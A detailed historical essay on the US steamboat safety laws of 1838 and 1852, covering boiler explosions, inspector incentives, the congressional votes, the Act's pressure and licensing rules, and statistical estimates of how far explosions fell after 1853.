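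In June the *Pulaski* exploded off the Carolina coast, killing 138 people by the Senate committee's count. Some lawmakers wanted to ban high-pressure engines until people understood them better. Others thought this too drastic and proposed licences, inspections and locked safety valves. Timothy Childs, a Whig congressman, won an amendment that would have fined a boat's owner $5,000 for every person an explosion killed. The committee counted 120 dead on the *Moselle*, so the fine for that explosion would have been $600,000, when a large new lake steamer cost $100,000. White thinks the fine might have given owners a real reason to be careful, but might also have frightened people out of the business.

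The Senate replaced the fine with a rule about evidence. Van Buren approved the Act on July 7, 73 days after the *Moselle* exploded. In late June he had approved a separate law appointing people to test inventions for preventing explosions, so Congress evidently knew it had not settled the technical question.

### Inspectors whom the owners paid

Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboats to have a new federal licence from October 1, 1838, and owners had to give the customs collector certificates showing that inspectors had examined the hull within the past year and the boilers within the past six months. The penalty for running without a licence was $500, half of which went to the informer. The Act created no enforcement agency and owners paid the inspectors, so it cost the Treasury very little, which may have made it easier for opponents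 of federal spending to accept.

For his 1848 report, Patent Commissioner Edmund Burke asked customs collectors and others what had gone wrong with the Act. Most of the answers Mashaw sets out concern the inspectors.

A federal district judge appointed the inspectors when an owner or captain asked him to. They had to be "skilled and competent" and could not have an interest in making engines or boilers. But judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the men who applied. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, though the Act allowed one person to inspect both. A captain with a sound hull and a bad boiler could look for an inspector who knew hulls but not boilers, and since his boat called at ports in many districts, he could also look for the most lenient inspector along the river.

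The fee encouraged this. An inspector got five dollars for each hull or set of boilers, paid by the owner or captain. A boat needed one hull inspection and two boiler inspections a year, for a total of $15. Inspecting the whole American fleet of about 1,000 registered steamboats would have brought in about $15,000 a year, shared among the inspectors in every port. An inspector who condemned a boiler earned the same five dollars as one who passed it but could expect to lose the owner's business, so inspectors who competed for fees had a reason to be lenient.

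The Senate committee found in 1840 that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, taking the captain's word that all was well. The Act set no penalty for this and did not provide for the inspectors' removal.

An honest inspector had little to go on either. He had to judge whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act set no minimum thickness for the iron and no limit on the pressure. Nor did it require a hydrostatic test, and without one he could not find the worst faults. Builders punched the rivet holes cold, and when the holes in two plates didn't line up, they forced the rivets in, which weakened the seam in a way nobody could see from outside. White describes an inspector who missed a recent patch on a boat's boiler, which the engineers had not mentioned to him.

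The test in the 1832 bill would have exposed faults like these, because a weak seam would have leaked or split in front of the inspector. Congress also left minimum standards out of the Act, though the Franklin Institute had recommended them two years earlier.

An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could record it, but the Act did not expressly tell the customs collector to refuse a licence when the certificate was unfavourable. Invention & Technology concludes that there was virtually no way to stop a boat that had failed inspection.

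### Rules for the crew

The Act required owners to employ "experienced and skilful engineers" but did not define the words or set up an examination. An owner who hired badly became liable for damage to passengers' property if the boiler exploded, so an engineer's skill came into question only after the disaster. In 1844 an association of engineers in Cincinnati asked Congress for training and licences. In January of that year Congressman Tibbatts introduced a bill to set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats. The Papers of Abraham Lincoln reproduces it as *A Bill To amend an act*. Burke thought licensing after a strict examination would do more good than any other change. He observed that the army and navy already examined their doctors, although a bad doctor killed people one at a time and a bad engineer killed many at once.

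Two of the Act's most specific rules were mistakes. It required boats to open the safety valve at every stop or face a $200 fine, but this could expose the boiler's flues if the pump was not running. It also required iron rods or chains in place of the hemp ropes that connected the wheel to the rudder, because a fire could burn through rope and leave the boat without steering. The iron made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843 and let courts dismiss charges against people who had honestly feared that the iron was unsafe. Congress did not correct the safety-valve rule then.

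The harshest section made any captain, engineer, pilot or other crew member guilty of manslaughter, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour, if his misconduct, negligence or inattention caused a death. Juries were reluctant to convict a man of manslaughter when he had only been careless. Burke counted eighteen federal prosecutions under the Act in its first decade. Eight ended in acquittal or dismissal, one was still undecided, and nine ended in conviction, but six of the nine convicted defendants later escaped all or part of the penalty.

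Juries seldom imposed prison sentences, but more convictions might not have helped much. An engineer worked close to the boilers and was likely to be among the first to die in an explosion. The Senate committee wrote that engineers grew so used to danger that they stopped feeling it. An engineer who did not fear being scalded to death was unlikely to be more careful for fear of prison.

### The explosion as evidence

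The section that replaced Childs's fine changed who had to prove negligence in lawsuits. Normally an injured passenger had to prove that the owner or crew had been negligent, which was hard when the boiler lay in pieces on the riverbed and the best witnesses were dead. Under the Act, the explosion itself was *prima facie* evidence of negligence, meaning that it proved negligence unless the owner could show that nobody had been careless. The U.S. Supreme Court later described a similar shift for owners and captains who had neglected the Act's rules. If someone was then injured, the owner or captain had to prove that the neglect had not caused the injury.

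This rule was strong enough that Burke's informants complained it came close to making owners pay for every explosion, whoever was at fault, but few people sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to the poverty of many owners, who could pay little even if they lost. If an owner's only valuable property was his boat, the explosion that injured his passengers also destroyed what they might have claimed. Not every state clearly allowed heirs to sue over a death, either. Burke wanted Congress to give heirs that right and to make the shareholders of steamboat companies personally liable.

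He also reported a complaint that the rule had driven respectable owners out of the business and left it to less responsible ones. This was hearsay, and owners had an interest in repeating it, but it is plausible because the owners with the most money to lose in a lawsuit were also those who could best afford good boilers.

Other members of Congress went back to the idea of a fine. A House bill among the Papers of Abraham Lincoln would have fined owners between $500 and $5,000 when an explosion killed someone, and required inspectors to work in front of two disinterested witnesses.

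In 1840 the Senate committee believed that the Act had "undoubtedly contributed, in some degree" to safety, but it also reported about 200 deaths in the past year, more than the earlier average. About 150 of those people died when the *Lexington* burned on Long Island Sound, so the total is a poor test of the boiler rules. Explosions on the western waters killed 39 people in 1839, far fewer than in the spring of 1838, but 1838 was so bad that almost any year after it would have looked like an improvement. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for the growth of traffic and for the long decline in accidents that had begun before 1838, they found no measurable effect from the Act.

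## How Congress passed the Steamboat Act of 1852

The Congress that replaced the Act of 1838 was more worried about slavery than about boilers. It met in December 1851, a little over a year after the Compromise of 1850, a group of laws that admitted California as a free state and, through the Fugitive Slave Act, forced the free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois wanted to treat the Compromise as a "final settlement" and drop the subject. According to ProQuest's *Thirty-Second Congress*, the House voted 101 to 64 for a resolution to that effect, but the quarrel continued. Harriet Beecher Stowe's anti-slavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* came out as a book in March 1852. In August Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts tried to repeal the Fugitive Slave Act, but only three other senators joined him.

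Democrats held 127 seats in the House and 36 in the Senate, while Whigs held 85 and 22. Smaller parties held the rest, and several of them had grown out of the fight over the Compromise. President Millard Fillmore was a Whig.

### Twelve years of drafts

The Senate Committee on Commerce sent the Senate a bill with its 1840 report, and Mashaw found that the committee had already recommended many of the technical provisions of the 1852 act. The committee wanted a "compulsory, rigid, scrutinizing inspection" by sworn officers.

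Steamboat engineers inspired the next serious draft, which John Tibbatts, a Kentucky Democrat, introduced in January 1844. The U.S. Congress's *A Bill To amend an act* would have had a board of five practising chief engineers in every port of entry examine anyone who wanted to run a high-pressure steamboat engine. A judge would have appointed the first board on the advice of the local engineers' association, and licensed engineers would have elected later boards. A chief engineer would have needed six years' experience, or two if he had served an apprenticeship in building engines, and would have paid the board $10 for his diploma. The bill would also have set aside $20,000 for engineers' schools in Cincinnati and St. Louis, and repealed both the safety-valve rule of 1838 and the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

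The bill would in effect have let engineers control entry to their own trade. James Bowlin, a Missouri Democrat, reintroduced it on February 9, 1848, using a printed copy from 1844 with his own name written in. Twenty days later the Commerce Committee reported it back and the House laid it aside. In his report later that year, the patent commissioner favoured licensing engineers but otherwise preferred lawsuits and insurance to further regulation. His advice was weak because insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842.

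Bernhardt dates the redrafting of the steamboat law to 1850. By the spring of 1852 Senator John Davis, a Whig and former governor of Massachusetts, was managing the bill in the Senate as chairman of the committee on steam safety. In May Captain Thomas Haldeman, who had seen the *Knoxville* explode, wrote to Davis about "this Bill of yours". He said that people in the West had been trying for years to get rid of the 1838 Act, which he called "a constant tax without the first particle of benefit". In the House, *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303*, from the Voteview database of congressional votes, lists David Seymour, a New York Democrat, as the bill's sponsor. The bill therefore had a leading supporter in each party.

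### What the supporters wanted

**The engineers** wanted protection from cheap competitors. One of them complained in 1853 that boats with two engines had created a sudden demand for engineers, which owners met by hiring young men with no mechanical training. These men worked for lower wages and ran the boats faster. He repeated Haldeman's old estimate that fewer than one in twenty could work out the pressure at which a safety valve would open. Many trained mechanics had gone back to the workshops, and others had stayed on the river and obeyed their captains to keep their jobs.

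An examination would keep out dangerous engineers, but it would also keep out competent men willing to work for less, and so raise wages for everyone who passed. Engineers could want it for both reasons. They also had their reputations to defend, because the public tended to blame every engineer for every explosion.

The engineers also objected to the negligence presumption. They argued that it treated them as guilty until they proved their innocence, and they appealed to the Fifth and Sixth Amendments, which protect people accused of crimes. They had probably misread the law, because Congress had written the presumption for lawsuits against owners, and a prosecutor who charged an engineer with manslaughter still had to prove that he had been negligent. But the misreading led engineers to make the same demand as owners.

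Steamboat men met in the river cities to discuss the bill, proposed changes and sent delegates to Washington. The delegates included Alfred Guthrie, president of the Chicago engineers' association, and Benjamin Crawford, a foundryman who led the Pittsburgh association. Guthrie had investigated explosions for decades at his own expense, sometimes boarding boats disguised as an ordinary traveller to question the engineer. He had also invented an alarm that used floats to warn of low water. Haldeman disliked it and preferred Cadwallader Evans's safety guard, the alloy device that Haldeman had recommended after the *Knoxville* explosion. Guthrie and Crawford later became supervising inspectors under the Act, and Haldeman became a local inspector, so all three had an interest in the offices they were asking Congress to create.

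Western owners wanted to end the presumption and change who paid for inspection. The Act's text shows that they did not fully get both, although Langlois and colleagues write that they did. Under the 1838 system, an owner paid the inspector $15 a year for three certificates. The U.S. Congress's 1852 law, *An Act to Amend an act*, put inspectors on government salaries but charged each owner $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat. Salaries for the fifty local inspectors and nine supervisors came to $56,300 a year. Every thousand boats brought in $20,000 to $35,000, so taxpayers probably covered part of the cost, but each owner paid more than before.

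The Act did not clearly end the presumption either. It made owners liable for damage caused by neglecting its requirements or by defects they knew about. It repealed any earlier law "inconsistent" with it but did not mention the presumption, so a lawyer could still argue that the presumption survived.

Owners also supported licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that they faced a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. More people would trust steamboats if every boat had a trained engineer, but each owner could save money by hiring a less trained one and relying on the others to protect the industry's reputation. Requiring licences removed that temptation for every owner. It also shifted some of the cost of choosing and training engineers to the government and the engineers.

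**Scientists and inventors** contributed mostly through earlier work. In 1836 the Franklin Institute had asked for inspection and minimum standards, but Bernhardt found that most working engineers could not follow its reports. Evans had won the Treasury's approval for his device through a Navy commission. The engineers accepted a clause requiring fusible alloy on boilers without seeing that it implied distrust of their judgment.

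**Editors** also supported the law, including some outside the party newspapers. *Scientific American*, a New York weekly for inventors and mechanics, continued to support it after Congress passed it. In December 1852, captains, pilots and engineers in one port petitioned Congress because few boats had the required equipment. The weekly's article *Action against the New Steamboat Law* said that the petitioners' real aim was repeal and that Congress would disgrace itself by listening to them. Some of the engineers who signed may have belonged to the associations that had campaigned for the Act.

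**The travelling public** was the largest and least organised group. According to Langlois and colleagues, passengers on the western rivers travelled about 1,420 million miles in 1852, up from 385 million in 1838. People far from those rivers also cared about danger to passengers. In March 1852 the Maine Legislature asked Congress for laws against the abuse of passengers on the steamers to California.

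### The owners who said no

A year after the bill passed, an engineer who had been in Washington at the time described the opposition in a letter in Scientific American, *The New Steamboat Law*. He wrote that the bill's drafters had wanted to include ferries and canal boats, but thought they could not get this through the House. He also wrote that it was "extremely doubtful" any bill would pass because of the opposition of "Mr. Vanderbilt and others". Cornelius Vanderbilt ran steamships out of New York and was one of the richest shipowners in the country. The supporters accepted a narrower law rather than none. The engineer was proud of his part in the campaign, but his account of the ferries matches the Act, which exempted them along with tugs, towing boats and small canal steamers.

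Eastern owners had less reason than western owners to want a new law. Most of their boats ran at low pressure, so they could regard explosions as a western problem, although low-pressure boilers also burst. A rich company also had more to lose from a stricter law than the part-owners of a single riverboat did.

In 1840 a group of owners had told Congress that steamboats were getting steadily safer and that sailing ships caused far greater losses. They were right about the trend. The death rate from explosions on the western rivers fell from 1.15 per million person-miles in 1830 to 0.10 in 1839. But the owners had no good answer to why the remaining deaths should happen if a cheap test would prevent them.

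### Property and the Constitution

John Burke thought that constitutional doubts held Congress back. He wrote that Americans of the time welcomed government help for business but rejected government control. His evidence for the doubts was partly a story that boat owners had told Treasury investigators in the early 1830s that the government had no right to interfere in the matter of explosions. Mashaw read Treasury secretary Samuel Ingham's letter reporting on the inquiry and found that owners had refused to cooperate, but he found no mention of them denying the government's power.

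Burke also cited Senator Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri, who in 1833 wanted the Judiciary Committee to study explosions. Burke thought Benton feared for the rights of the states, but Mashaw found Benton's meaning unclear. The Senate voted his proposal down. David Currie, a legal scholar who read the constitutional debates of the period, found that no one in either house questioned whether the steamboat laws were constitutional. Since *Gibbons v. Ogden*, an 1824 Supreme Court case about a steamboat monopoly, lawyers had accepted that Congress's power to regulate commerce between states covered navigation.

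Mashaw has the better case on the record, but his evidence does not remove the objection from principle. Opponents in 1852 argued from private property and individual liberty, and these arguments did not require them to claim that Congress lacked the power to act. According to Burke, Senator Robert Stockton of New Jersey asked whether a man's property was still his own once a federal officer controlled it. A law can partly accommodate such an objection. The Act let owners appeal against inspectors' decisions, and let inspectors depart from some boiler rules where those rules would be "unjust", if it was safe to do so.

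More surprisingly, Southern members did not raise the constitutional question. If Congress could regulate whatever moved between the states, it might one day restrict the sale of enslaved people across state lines. Senator Calhoun had a similar fear in 1836, when he opposed Jackson's plan to keep abolitionist pamphlets out of the Southern mails because he did not want Congress to decide which printed matter was dangerous. Boiler inspection seems to have looked harmless by comparison.

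### The disasters of 1851 and 1852

The steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson on July 28, 1852, after racing another boat on the way to New York. Estimates of the number killed range from fifty to more than eighty. The dead included a former mayor of New York, the landscape designer Andrew Jackson Downing and a sister of the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne. The House passed the steamboat bill 28 days later, and popular accounts often say the fire forced Congress to act.

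Other disasters had also built support for the bill. The *Redstone* on the Ohio and the *Saluda* on the Missouri both exploded in April. On August 20, five days before the House voted, the *Atlantic*, crowded with immigrants, sank in Lake Erie after colliding with another vessel. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 300.

Death totals for the year vary widely. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than seven hundred people in the eight months before the Act. The engineer who wrote to *Scientific American* reported more than five hundred deaths in seven months on the Mississippi and its tributaries. Both figures look too high for explosions alone. Langlois and colleagues give rates of explosions and deaths per million person-miles, which can be multiplied by their traffic figures to get totals for the western rivers.

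| Year | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | 14 | 282 | 0.475 |
| 1847 | 15 | 156 | 0.115 |
| 1848 | 17 | 129 | 0.084 |
| 1849 | 10 | 126 | 0.083 |
| 1850 | 16 | 256 | 0.158 |
| 1851 | 10 | 150 | 0.084 |
| 1852 | 16 | 238 | 0.117 |

Fires, collisions and explosions in other waters may account for some of the difference. Even so, the table shows why people could feel less safe even though travel had become safer. In 1852 the risk per mile was about a quarter of what it had been in 1838, but almost as many people died. Newspapers reported the deaths, but readers could not work out the risk per mile because nobody had yet counted person-miles.

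The *Henry Clay* probably affected the timing of the Act more than its contents. The fire cannot explain a bill that Haldeman was discussing with Davis in May, or provisions that went back to 1840. The boat had been racing, but Congress did not ban racing, though New York did soon afterwards. The boat also had only two lifeboats for more than five hundred people, yet the Act let inspectors excuse river steamers from carrying more than one if they had other means of saving life. A Congress responding to the *Henry Clay* would surely have dealt with both problems. The Act did require a life preserver or float for every passenger, along with fire pumps and gaps between hot metal and wood, but the bill of 1832 had already included lifeboats and firefighting equipment.

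The fire could still have helped to pass the bill. The engineer in Washington thought its fate very uncertain, and the session was due to end on August 31. A disaster that killed prominent New Yorkers may have won votes in the region where owners were fighting hardest. The 1838 law has a similar history. The Senate passed a bill that January, and the House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded. Public attention to the fire soon faded. In late 1852 Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* complained that nobody talked about the *Henry Clay* any more.

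### The vote of August 25

The House passed the bill by 147 votes to 27. Langlois and colleagues note that most of the opponents were Democrats, but most Democrats who voted must have supported the bill. Even if every Whig and every member of a smaller party had voted yes, they would have supplied only 106 votes, so at least 41 Democrats voted for the bill and at most 27 voted against it.

A similar calculation shows that the bill had support in both free and slave states, though less decisively. The free states had 142 seats, so at least five yes votes came from slave states. The number was probably much higher, because 59 members did not vote. If members from free and slave states were absent at the same rate, about 106 free-state members voted, and at least 41 yes votes came from slave states.

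Two other votes on the same day show how unusual this was. According to Voteview's *32nd Congress > House > Vote 305*, the House voted 116 to 48 to give Michigan a right of way and public land for a ship canal around the falls of St. Mary, between Lake Superior and Lake Huron. According to *32nd Congress > Senate > Vote 190*, also from Voteview, the Senate voted 35 to 23 to pass a bill sponsored by Davis to improve rivers and harbours.

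| Measure | Chamber | Yes | No | Share in favour (%) | Fewest Democrats who can have voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat safety | House | 147 | 27 | 84 | 41 |
| Michigan canal | House | 116 | 48 | 71 | 10 |
| Rivers and harbours | Senate | 35 | 23 | 60 | 10 |

The last column is calculated as if every Whig and smaller-party member voted yes, so the true figures are probably higher. Each of the other two bills had some Democratic support. But federal spending on transport still divided the parties, as it had for a generation, with Whigs generally in favour and Democrats suspicious. At least 21 of the 48 members who voted against the canal did not vote against steamboat inspection, though some of them may have been absent.

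Langlois and colleagues suggest that the large majority may reflect changing attitudes to government interference with private property, while White thinks that Americans' ideas about government had not changed. The other two votes support White's view, because members who had come to favour an active federal government should have supported the canal and the harbours in similar numbers. The test is imperfect because a member could oppose spending without opposing regulation. Public works cost money and helped particular places, while boiler inspection cost the Treasury little and protected passengers everywhere.

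Fillmore signed the Act on August 30, the day before Congress adjourned, so the Senate must have either passed the same text already or accepted the House's version within five days. Congress finished the steamboat bill in the same week that it took up slavery again, with Sumner's failed attempt on August 26 to repeal the Fugitive Slave Act.

### Pressure, iron and water

The Act had forty-four sections, compared with thirteen in the 1838 law, and covered passenger steamers. Boats that carried only freight stayed under the old law, so the Act did nothing for their crews.

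Congress set 110 pounds per square inch as the highest working pressure for a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors had to rate other boilers by comparing their strength with this standard. Since the pull on the iron grows with the boiler's width and shrinks with its thickness, the calculation is

allowed pressure = 110 × (42 ÷ diameter) × (thickness ÷ 0.25).

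A boiler 48 inches across with quarter-inch walls could run at about 96 pounds. A 42-inch boiler that rust had worn down to three-sixteenths of an inch could run at about 82. Narrow boilers could not run above 110 pounds, however strong, because an inspector could not test any high-pressure boiler above 165 pounds and the test had to be one and a half times the working pressure.

Inspectors had to carry out this hydrostatic test once a year. The 1832 bill would have required a test every three months at three times the working pressure. For the standard boiler, that meant 330 pounds per square inch, which would have put a stress of 27,720 pounds on each square inch of iron and might have damaged sound seams. The milder test produced a stress of 13,860 pounds, well above the 9,240 pounds the iron bore in service. It would still reveal a badly weakened boiler, though not necessarily one that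 would fail later in the year. Inspectors could also visit between the annual tests and order repairs.

Manufacturers had to stamp each plate of boiler iron with their name, the place of manufacture, the quality of the iron and whether they had hammered it. Anyone who built or used an unstamped boiler forfeited $500, and anyone who forged a stamp could get two years in prison. A buyer could not see a flaw inside a rolled plate, but after an explosion investigators could now use the stamp to find out who had made it.

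The Act allowed inspectors to take one safety valve out of the crew's control if they thought it necessary for safety, although many accounts wrongly say that it required a locked valve. It also made overloading a valve an offence, with a fine of $200 and up to eighteen months in prison.

Congress also required boilers to have a fusible alloy that would melt and let out steam. On existing boats, the alloy on the outside boilers had to melt at the highest working pressure, and the alloy on the inner boilers at ten pounds more. Around 110 pounds, a rise of ten pounds makes steam only about six degrees Fahrenheit hotter. The alloy therefore had to melt at almost exactly the right temperature, but the Franklin Institute had shown in the 1830s that most mixtures of lead and tin melt over a range of temperatures.

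The 1852 Act required high-pressure boilers to hold at least four inches of water above the flues, and boats to have a way to keep it there "whether such vessel is in motion or not". This corrected a mistake in the 1838 Act, which had ordered crews to open the valve at landings but had not required them to keep pumping. An engineer who let the water fall below three inches faced a $100 fine, and six to eighteen months in prison if an explosion followed. The 1838 Act had set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for manslaughter, which juries would seldom impose. The three-inch limit was smaller than the error that the Senate committee had found in gauge cocks, so an engineer could not rely on them alone to obey it, and Congress required a water gauge as well.

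### Licences and the nine supervisors

Engineers and pilots needed a licence, renewed yearly, from two local inspectors, one of hulls and one of boilers. The inspectors assessed an engineer's character, habits, knowledge and experience, and could revoke his licence for negligence. Anyone who employed an unlicensed engineer or pilot forfeited $100. If a licensed engineer on a river boat judged that damaged machinery made it unsafe to continue, the captain could overrule him, but the captain and owners then became liable for any resulting injury to passengers, however careful they had been.

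The engineers had wanted to elect their own examiners. Congress instead had the district judge, the customs collector and a supervising inspector choose the local inspectors in each of twenty-five districts, with the Treasury secretary's approval. Inspectors earned from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans, and lost their jobs if they took a fee from an owner. Owners could no longer look for a more lenient inspector in another district, because inspectors could not overrule another district's repair order and collectors in every district except San Francisco had to share the names of engineers, pilots and boats that inspectors had refused.

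The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, with the Senate's consent, at $1,500 a year. They had to know steam navigation, and they met at least once a year to write rules for the local boards and for boats passing one another. They also heard appeals. Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give their reasons in writing, and Mashaw believes this was the first national law to require written reasons for an administrative decision. The Treasury secretary paid the supervisors but had no power to write their rules.

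Congress left open the question of why boilers burst. It told the supervisors to collect evidence from experienced people on "the causes of the explosion of boilers", and the secretary to report it to Congress with proposals for further laws. Members who had never agreed on the cause could still vote for the inspections and expect the supervisors to keep looking for it. The rules for boats took effect on the western rivers on January 1, 1853, and in the rest of the country two months later.

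## What the 1852 Act did to steamboat safety

Few western boats were ready when the new law took effect in January 1853. In St. Louis, according to Scientific American, only one or two had the required equipment. Captains and engineers had petitioned for a delay, and Congress granted part of their request by letting inspectors excuse a boat for ninety days if its owner or captain was not to blame for the missing equipment. Scientific American, which had opposed any delay, conceded that some of the law's provisions needed changing.

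The supervising inspectors had started work well before the deadline. Mashaw found that they first met on October 27, 1852, and within a week had set rules for pilots, prepared forms for every certificate and ordered test pumps from the Navy Yard in Washington. The Treasury was slower and did not tell manufacturers how to stamp boiler iron until February 10, 1853, when the law was already in force.

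In March the local board at Cincinnati suspended the pilots of the *Fall City* and the *Pittsburgh*, which had collided in fog. The pilots had tried to avoid the collision, but they had not followed the new rules, which required them to sound their bells and whistles at least every two minutes. The board kept the suspensions short because the rules were new. In 1856 inspectors examined 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

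### Inspectors and their masters

The local inspectors came largely from the engineers' associations and mechanics' institutes of the river cities, and Bernhardt describes them as the most skilled engineers in the industry. This was a great improvement on the 1838 system, under which a judge might appoint a man who knew nothing about boilers, but it also let members of a trade decide who could enter it. In 1853 a Cincinnati engineers' association asked the supervisors to base licences on the associations' own examinations. The supervisors refused, saying that inspectors had to weigh the evidence themselves. They were less successful at keeping pilots from controlling entry to their trade. Mashaw cites Mark Twain's account of a pilots' association that gained this control because applicants needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, and once every licensed pilot had joined the association,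 nobody outside it could sign.

The service had little money. In 1853 the supervisors complained that some local boards were so badly paid that competent men would not stay. Six offices covered more than 2,400 miles of the Ohio and Mississippi. The Act gave the supervisors no funds for experiments, so in 1858 they had to ask the Treasury to pay for tests of fire-retardant paint, which did not work.

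Inspectors under the 1852 Act had more power over individuals than any earlier federal officer on the rivers. A pilot named Hamilton spent the Fourth of July drinking at every landing and then returning to the wheel. The local inspectors, who had known him for twenty years, said he had once let go of the wheel to shoot at the pilot of a passing boat, and they refused him a licence. Davis Embree, the supervising inspector at St. Louis, thought the punishment too harsh and warned that people would revolt against such "monstrous" powers. Hamilton sued the inspectors for $5,000 and lost. Others had better grounds for complaint. When a New York engineer who had lost his licence asked for a new examination, inspectors refused until he had settled their charge against him.

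The limit on pressure was harder to enforce. Some western boats had run at up to about 200 pounds per square inch, and the Act's ceiling was 110. The force on an engine's piston is roughly the steam pressure times the piston's area, so cutting the pressure from 200 pounds to 110 reduced that force by about 45 percent. An owner could accept a slower boat and lose business, or pay for a larger engine.

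Some inspectors seem to have spared owners that choice. In 1853 Alfred Guthrie, the supervising inspector at Chicago, complained about the pressures boats were carrying and said he had "no power over what the local inspectors do". The following year Embree ordered fusible alloy stamped for 150 and 160 pounds for the boats at St. Louis. Inner boilers needed alloy set ten pounds above the working pressure, so his order is consistent with boats running at 150 pounds.

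Party politics also affected the service. Most of the first supervisors were Whigs. After the Democrat Franklin Pierce became president in March 1853, the Treasury began to replace them, and by the autumn of 1854 five of the nine supervisors were gone, including Guthrie, who had helped to draft the law. He wrote to Pierce that his successor, Isaac Lewis, was "profoundly ignorant of the subject". In a flyer, someone signing as "an engineer" wrote that Lewis had refused to give a boat a hydrostatic test because he did not know how. Benjamin Crawford, at Pittsburgh, kept his post until the late 1850s by passing himself off as a Democrat.

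Bernhardt draws on the Treasury's correspondence, which probably makes the inspection service look more quarrelsome than it was, because people seldom wrote to the Treasury to say that an inspection had gone well. But the letters do show that Democrats and Whigs could vote for the same inspections and still fight over who would carry them out.

### Counting the explosions

The supervisors' statistics for 1857 showed an 80 percent fall in deaths on the western rivers, from 1,571 in the five years before the Act to 315 in the five years after. Mashaw points out that the earlier total came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors who investigated the same accidents. Halving the earlier total to allow for this leaves about 790 deaths, so the fall would be about 60 percent.

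Langlois and colleagues built a better series of explosion rates. They used directories of lost steamboats to correct the newspaper and government accident counts, and measured traffic with estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year from 1825 to 1860. Explosions per million person-miles peaked at 0.101 in 1830 and had fallen to 0.0079 by 1852. The rate dropped to 0.0022 in 1853, the first year of the new inspections, and was still 0.0022 in 1860.

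Comparing longer periods gives much the same result as comparing single years, which can mislead because five explosions instead of ten would halve a year's rate. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives 103 explosions and 1,191 deaths from 1845 to 1852, and 47 explosions and 578 deaths from 1853 to 1860. Travel grew by about 70 percent between the two periods, so explosions per person-mile fell by 74 percent and deaths per person-mile by 72 percent.

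These figures cover only boiler explosions. Boats also burned, collided and struck sunken trees, so the figures do not show how safe river travel was overall.

### How much was the law's doing?

Steamboats were already getting safer, so simply comparing the years before and after the Act overstates its effect. Langlois and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They related the logarithm of the yearly explosion rate to the passage of time, the average age of the boats, the number of people each boat carried, and a marker for the years from 1853 on. They did the same for the death rate.

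The coefficient on the marker was −1.049 for explosions and −1.755 for deaths. Because the rates are in logarithms, each coefficient has to be converted:

change in the rate = e^(coefficient) − 1.

The explosion rate was about 65 percent lower than it would otherwise have been (e^(−1.049) ≈ 0.35), and deaths were about 83 percent lower (e^(−1.755) ≈ 0.17). These estimates are imprecise. Their statistical margins imply a fall of about a third to four-fifths in explosions, and about two-fifths to 95 percent in deaths. Deaths are harder to estimate because one explosion might kill nobody and the next a hundred people.

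A similar marker for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant. The study also tested false start dates for the 1852 law. Dates around 1848 or 1850 produced no significant drop, while 1854 and 1856 produced a significant drop, but a weaker one than the true date. This is the best evidence that something changed in 1853 in particular.

They then used the pattern of the years before inspection to project what would have happened without it.

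| Year | Actual explosions per million person-miles | Projected without the Act | Actual below projected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.0022 | 0.0095 | 77 |
| 1854 | 0.0048 | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 1855 | 0.0029 | 0.0075 | 61 |
| 1856 | 0.0013 | 0.0064 | 80 |
| 1857 | 0.0014 | 0.0057 | 75 |
| 1858 | 0.0018 | 0.0056 | 68 |
| 1859 | 0.0026 | 0.0049 | 48 |
| 1860 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 | 42 |

Applying the projection to the actual traffic gives about 131 explosions over the eight years, about eighty more than occurred. If the additional explosions had been as deadly as the actual ones, they would have killed about a thousand people.

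The gap narrows over time because the projection assumes that safety would have kept improving quickly without the Act. Several changes support this assumption. In the years before 1852, many boats acquired a separate "doctor" pump that fed the boilers even when the boat was stopped, glass water gauges became practical, and builders replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron. Between 1840 and 1860, the share of boats with five or more owners also fell from 32 to 14 percent, and a sole owner had more reason to watch his engineer.

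But the improvement seems to have slowed by the 1840s. The average explosion rate for 1848 to 1852 was only about 23 percent below the average for 1841 to 1845. In the projection, the rate falls by 61 percent between 1853 and 1860. If the slower pace would have continued without the Act, the Act prevented more explosions than the table suggests.

The study has other weaknesses. It is a first draft from 1994 with 36 yearly observations, only eight of them from after the Act. Two of its tables give slightly different rates for 1854 and 1856. For one test of whether the pattern changed after 1852, the study reports a statistic of 5.31, but its own figures give about 3.9. That is still above the 2.71 needed for significance, so the conclusion stands. A harder problem is that every part of the Act began at about the same time. The study gives most of the credit to the hydrostatic test, but the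 data cannot separate the test's effect from that of the licences or the repair orders.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have mattered more than federal rules. They did not test this, and it is hard to reconcile with the timing. The government reprinted the Franklin Institute's findings in 1849, yet explosions killed far more people on the western rivers in 1850 and 1852 than in 1848 or 1849. Mashaw attributes the Act's success to how Congress organised the inspectors, who had steady posts, licensing power and the authority to fill gaps in the law. His evidence is mostly reports by the supervisors, who tended to credit the Act for every narrow escape. But his explanation fits the sudden drop in 1853 better, because the inspectors were new that year.

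### The Evans safety guard

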